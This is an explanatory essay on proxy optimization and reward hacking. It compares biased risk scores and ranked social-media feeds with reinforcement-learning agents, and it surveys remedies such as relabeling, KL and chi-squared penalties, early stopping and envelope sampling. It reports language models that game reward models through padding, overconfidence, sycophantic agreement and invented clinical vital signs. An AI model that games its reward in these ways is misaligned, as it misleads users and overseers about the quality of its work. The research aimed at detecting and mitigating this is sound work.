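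Retraining would not reliably fix the pneumonia model either. A new version would rate asthma patients high-risk, so doctors would admit them again. The patients would then do well, and the next version would rate them low-risk. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if outcomes are not too sensitive to changes in the predictor, and that otherwise it can fail to converge. A rule that admits only patients above a cutoff can turn a small change in the score into a large change in treatment.

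### When the people scored do the searching

People can also respond to predictions on purpose. The standard model is a game from *Strategic Classification* (2015), in which a Jury publishes a rule for classifying people. A Contestant sees the rule and may change their recorded features, at a cost, to get a better result. The Jury wants its decisions to match the Contestant's true class, so it needs a rule that still works after people respond to it.

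For example, suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 600. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and for $50 an applicant can raise the score by a point without becoming any more likely to repay. Everyone between 580 and 600 will then pay to reach 600. A bank that expects this can raise the cutoff to 620, which again restricts loans to people whose original score is above 600. But applicants with original scores between 600 and 620 now have to spend up to $1,000 to get a loan they already qualified for under the old cutoff.

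Perdomo and colleagues describe this game as a special case of performative prediction, with $D(f)$ determined by how people respond to the rule. The order of moves matters. According to *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), a decision-maker who only reacts to applicants' behavior can end up letting them lead. In one setting, where applicants want the best possible score and the decision-maker uses a common statistical model, both sides prefer that outcome.

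Strategic classification involves real search. Applicants try things, keep what raises the proxy, and may discover tricks that don't appear in the bank's records. More pressure also does more damage. If the loan were worth $2,000, everyone within 40 points of the cutoff would pay to reach it. But the applicants do the searching, and its strength depends on what they stand to gain and how cheaply they can change their features. A larger model or a longer training run strengthens the search only if the more accurate model happens to rely on features that are easier to fake.

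### Ranked feeds

Social media feeds fall somewhere between the risk score and the agent. A typical feed is built around a model, fitted to past behavior, that predicts whether a user will click on, like or reply to a post. The platform uses the predictions to choose a few posts from a very large supply, then trains the model on what users do with them. The proxy is engagement, and the goal, on one reasonable view, is to show people what they would want to see if they thought about it.

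In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between engagement and user satisfaction on Twitter. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data interface to collect the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users answered questions about every tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

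| Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Users want to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Users want to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author is hostile to the user's political opponents | +0.24 |
| User feels better about political opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Unlike the hospital, a feed has an obvious base policy, which is to show the newest posts first. Judged by users' stated preferences, the algorithm did very slightly better than this policy overall, but worse on political tweets. Doing worse than the base policy is the second of the two conditions for reward hacking that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed.

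Milli and colleagues also built each user a feed of the ten tweets that user most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty collected. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the user's opponents stayed about the same. Users' stated preferences are therefore another proxy, at least if the goal includes a society whose members tolerate each other.

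The comparison covers one moment, so it can't show feedback. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that feeds change their users. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X (formerly Twitter) to the ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed engaged more, and their opinions became more conservative. Switching to the chronological feed had little effect on people's views or whom they followed, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2026), so the ranked feed's effects seem to last after people leave it. The next version of the predictor will be trained on data from people whom this version has changed.

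A study of 715 X users by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues suggests how such a loop might go wrong. The accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, with a correlation of 0.30, but the values in posts the algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15 with the users' own, according to Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan con los* (2026). Replies may be the reason, because they matched people's values less well than likes and reposts did, and a reply could count up to 27 times as much as a like, according to X's documentation. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but at that maximum they would carry about two-thirds of the total weight if every other interaction counted as one like.

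The researchers propose that users argue with posts they dislike and are then shown more of them. The study tracked engagement for a day and did not follow this feedback loop as it developed, as Petrova (2026) notes in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*. According to Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, X's former head of product blamed the part of the system that predicts replies and said that X had since adjusted it.

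Feeds are also subject to the kind of search that strategic classification describes. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking what spreads, which gradually changes the posts available to rank. A click predictor that only chooses from existing posts can therefore end up choosing posts that nobody would have written without it.

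### Who compares the outcomes

Feedback removes one of the main reasons for treating scores and agents separately. Even when every round of training is ordinary supervised learning, the error in a fitted score can shift from where the original records put it. Patrols can drift away from crime, and training programs away from the people they would help most. Feedback also makes the example of binge-watching on Netflix less clear-cut. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called it "agnostic" because it appeared only after training, but once a company retrains on viewing habits that its recommendations helped create, effects that appeared after one round of training are already present before the next.

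Retraining can cause drift, but it doesn't search for a score by its effects on people, because it never compares the data that two candidate scores would produce. Platforms add that comparison when they test ranking algorithms by giving different versions to different users and keeping the one that brings people back more often. Each version is judged on behavior it caused, as in the formula for performative optimality, but with engagement in place of prediction error. A feed developed this way is under real optimization pressure, even if its click predictor is no more of an agent than the health-cost score. The company runs the search a few versions at a time and can inspect each one before releasing the next. In reinforcement learning, the same comparison runs automatically over thousands of updates and over any behavior the policy can produce.

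## Do the same remedies work in both settings?

If biased scores are good precedents for misaligned agents, the methods that fixed the scores should also help with the agents. The health-cost score had an unusually simple fix, which was to train the model to predict something other than cost.

### A different label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, using the same inputs and excluding race. One predicted a patient's total costs, another predicted avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% by predicted total cost, 21.0% by predicted avoidable cost and 26.7% by predicted chronic conditions. Ranking by chronic conditions was worse at identifying expensive patients, since the group it ranked highest accounted for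 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the group ranked highest by total cost.

The auditors and the manufacturer then tried a mixed label, which combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost, on the manufacturer's national data. The rest of the product stayed the same. Under the original score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new score reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

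That figure probably overstates the improvement a little. The test counted chronic conditions, and the new label already included a prediction of health, so the test was close to the new training target. Blood pressure or laboratory results would have made a harder test. Recorded conditions also depend on who sees a doctor and gets a diagnosis, as with strokes, so this count may miss some remaining bias.

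Even so, one change removed most of the measured disparity, and the arithmetic of fitting explains why. Suppose the mixed label gives weight $w$ to cost $m$ and the rest to a health measure $h$, with both on the same scale as need $G$. The best prediction $f^*$ then has an average error of

$$f^*(x)-\mathbb{E}[G\mid x] = w\,\mathbb{E}[m-G\mid x] + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[h-G\mid x].$$

Each measure contributes error in proportion to its weight. If the developer halves the weight on cost, the error from cost also halves, and the error from the health measure grows only in proportion to that measure's weight. Training never rewards a prediction for being high, so removing one error doesn't lead the model to exploit another.

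Scores can still be biased after a correction if the developer changes the wrong thing. If a developer deletes an input but keeps the biased label, the model may infer the missing information from other inputs, as the admissions models did with gender. Changing the label works better because inferring that information no longer improves the model's fit.

### Correcting one bias in a reward

Now suppose a chatbot gives sound answers 90% of the time, padded answers 9% and overconfident answers 1%. A sound answer is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The reward model correctly scores sound answers at 1, but it scores padded answers at 3 and overconfident answers at 2. The developers notice the padding and correct the score for padded answers to 0. They then optimize the chatbot by the exponential reweighting from the sycophancy examples, with a penalty weight of 0.2.

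| Kind of answer | Before optimization | Optimized, original reward | Optimized, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 0.05% | 38% |
| Padded | 9% | 99.9% | 0.03% |
| Overconfident | 1% | 0.07% | 62% |

The correction cuts the reward's average error on the original chatbot's answers by 93%, from 0.29 to 0.02. That is a larger proportional reduction than the mixed label achieved, and it would nearly solve the problem for a predictor. Optimization, however, shifts the chatbot toward answers where the reward is still wrong. The optimized chatbot does far better than it would have without the correction, but still far worse than the original chatbot.

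In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) name this effect and demonstrate it in a real model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning against a public reward model. To discourage long answers, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens (word fragments), and ran each version four times.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
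|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change detectably. Training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

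The result is clearer than its explanation. Hedging takes words, so a penalty on every token discourages it even if the reward model doesn't score confident answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues note that reward models do tend to score confident answers higher, which would also discourage hedging. This experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed, and it used one small model and one reward model.

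They also retested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, this time by picking the best of several answers. One correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But picking the best answer means comparing answers to the same prompt, and within a single prompt the bias had often reversed or grown. Four of the five reward models ended up favoring shorter answers on general prompts, and all five favored longer answers on math problems. Performance on general prompts fell in two cases and rose in two others, and math accuracy dropped by 3.6 points in one case.

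The other correction estimates how much length contributes to the reward and subtracts it. It held up better, and still raised the true reward with four of the five reward models. Some corrections are therefore worth making despite the risk of substitution.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of sample answers can reliably tell a good correction from a bad one, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer. Unlike the invented chatbot, a second chatbot that never gave overconfident answers would become almost perfectly sound under the same corrected reward. A test on fixed sample answers would score that reward the same for both chatbots, because the outcome depends on what each chatbot can produce. A tester can instead judge the correction by optimizing against the reward before and after it, then comparing both the true reward and the other biases in the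 resulting answers.

None of the 30 published studies surveyed had done all of this. Five showed the true reward falling in some setting, though two of these showed it only in the new tests. Another 12 reported gains after optimization but did not track the other biases, and the rest did not measure the true reward after optimization. This leaves most of the corrections unproven but does not show that they failed. Even a full test can miss biases that researchers did not think to measure.

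Flattery is one thing that could be measured. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favor flattery.

### Holding the optimizer back

Other remedies leave the proxy as it is and limit how far the optimizer can go. The standard one for chatbots is a penalty on KL divergence from the base policy. It compares the two policies' choices in each situation, which works well enough for single replies, but over a long task small changes in each choice can add up. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy by this measure while the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

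Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize changes in the situations a policy reaches. Let $\mu_\pi$ be how often policy $\pi$ meets each situation and takes each action there, and $\mu_0$ the same for the base policy. Their measure of distance is

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_0}-1\right],$$

which rises much faster than KL divergence when a policy does things the base policy almost never did. The table shows the true reward in three simulators, with the best setting of each penalty. Higher, meaning less negative, is better.

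| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the worst outcomes, but in the pandemic and insulin simulators the KL penalty left the policy only about as good as it was before. The penalty on situations achieved roughly 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin simulators but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer who needs a proxy usually can't do.

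A simpler way to limit an optimizer is to stop it early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. Training first moves a policy directly toward higher proxy reward. Once the policy reaches the limits of what its environment allows, it has to move along them, and each further change in behavior raises the proxy reward by less. The developer estimates how much the proxy and true rewards could plausibly disagree, measured as an angle between them. The developer stops training when the proxy gain per unit of change is so small that, with an angle that large, further training could lower the true reward.

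They tested early stopping in thousands of small artificial environments. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs. Early stopping prevented the fall in every run, but the policies lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the four-fifths of runs where the reward would not have fallen, stopping early could only reduce it. The guarantee also depends on the developer's estimate of how much the proxy and the true reward disagree, and a developer who underestimates this may get no protection.

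Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the policy for the worst case. They consider every true reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and maximize the result under the least favorable one. If the proxy improves by $g$ standard deviations, the true reward improves, also in standard deviations, by at least

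$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

This is positive when $g$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is positive under the same condition, so both methods identify the same policies as improvements but guarantee different amounts of improvement. The condition is hard to meet when the proxy is weak. Since $g$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, a policy needs at least 44% of the greatest possible proxy gain for its distance when $r$ is 0.9, and at least 92% when $r$ is 0.4.

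In Liu and colleagues' experiments, their method got better worst-case results than the $\chi^2$ penalty alone, with a competitive true reward. But it guards against true rewards that may be quite unrealistic, and it needs more computing to estimate how far the policy has moved. A less cautious version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, but it loses some of its advantage when the true reward includes an unlisted feature. They also have no principled way to choose $r$. They tried nine values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

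These methods are of little use for the health-cost score. Stopping its training early would make its cost forecasts cruder and leave the gap between spending and sickness in place. Its training has no base policy to stay near. A hospital could keep its enrollment close to what doctors would have chosen without the score, but that would preserve the doctors' own biases. The closest equivalent to a weaker optimizer is a looser cutoff, which would probably narrow the disparity but require the hospital to pay for more places.

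### Spending a budget of true labels

Developers who can get a few expert judgments must choose which outputs to show the experts. They usually sample the model's current outputs, but this can easily miss a rare output that the proxy overrates, like action C in the three-action example.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose sampling where the optimizer is likely to go. They start with an AI judge whose scores will serve as the reward, and assume that both the true reward and the corrected judge lie within a certain distance of it. For each output $y$, they ask how probable it could become if someone optimized the model against any reward $f$ within that distance. The experts' sample then follows

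$$\rho^*(y) \propto \max_f \pi_f(y),$$

where $\pi_f$ is the model optimized for $f$. They call this the envelope. In practice, they optimize a model against the uncorrected judge, draw outputs from it, and keep the less probable ones more often. After experts label the sample, the developers correct the judge and train the real model against it.

The reweighting matters because of substitution. In the padding example, 99.9% of the answers sampled from the chatbot optimized for the original reward would be padded, so the experts would probably never see the overconfidence that comes next. Dandapanthula and colleagues found they needed the reweighting when a judge overrated several kinds of bad output by different amounts.

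In one test, a small model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. Another AI model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled notes.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labeling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
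| Trained after labeling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Eight well-chosen labels prevented the damage, though they barely improved quality over the untrained model. The "expert" was a third AI model, because the researchers could not have physicians review thousands of notes. It is still uncertain what physicians would have thought of them.

The second test used trivia questions with known answers. The user suggested a wrong answer before the model responded, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first and 37.7% of the time after optimization against the uncorrected judge. The error rate after optimization was still above 33% with 256 labels on ordinary answers, but it was 2.1% with 256 envelope labels. The model had only two possible answers to each question, so finding the bad ones was much easier than it would be in open-ended text.

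Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that developers usually can't verify the assumption that the true reward is close to the judge. If the judge's error exceeds the assumed distance, the envelope may not cover it.

Auditing a score is easier because the people it will rank are already on a list, and the hospital has their medical records. In contrast, many of the notes with invented vital signs did not exist until the researchers trained a model to write them. A hospital that could review only a few charts would still benefit from a milder version of envelope sampling. Few randomly chosen patients would be above the upper cutoff, so the hospital should review more of the patients near the top. Before adopting a new label, it should also review the patients whom the new score would move up, whom it could find without running an optimizer.

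### Some view of the true goal

All these remedies require information about the goal that the proxy replaced, a point Neth makes about proxies in general. One strategy is to keep changing the proxy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of limited resources, an agent reaches the best state if its proxy always tracks the attributes that currently matter most and least to true utility, while everything else stays constant. But the designers could build that proxy only if they could measure every attribute and knew how much each matters. Neth observes that people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies at once helps, but they can all miss the same unmeasured attribute.

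Neth also suggests deciding whether better measurement is worthwhile by comparing the best attainable outcome with the outcome of maximizing the proxy. In Neth's example with two attributes, those outcomes have utilities of 6.64 and 4.25, so measuring and maximizing true utility is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than about 2.4 units of utility. But estimating the loss from maximizing the proxy requires some idea of true utility.

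The least demanding strategy requires designers to know only whether things are getting better or worse. They optimize a proxy until performance on the true goal starts to fall, then stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. Neth finds this plausible for public policy, and for AI as long as the system allows people to switch it off. It suits the chatbot in the rare-flattery example, whose honesty improved before it collapsed. It would not have caught the bias in the health-cost score, which was there from the start, because there would have been no decline to notice.
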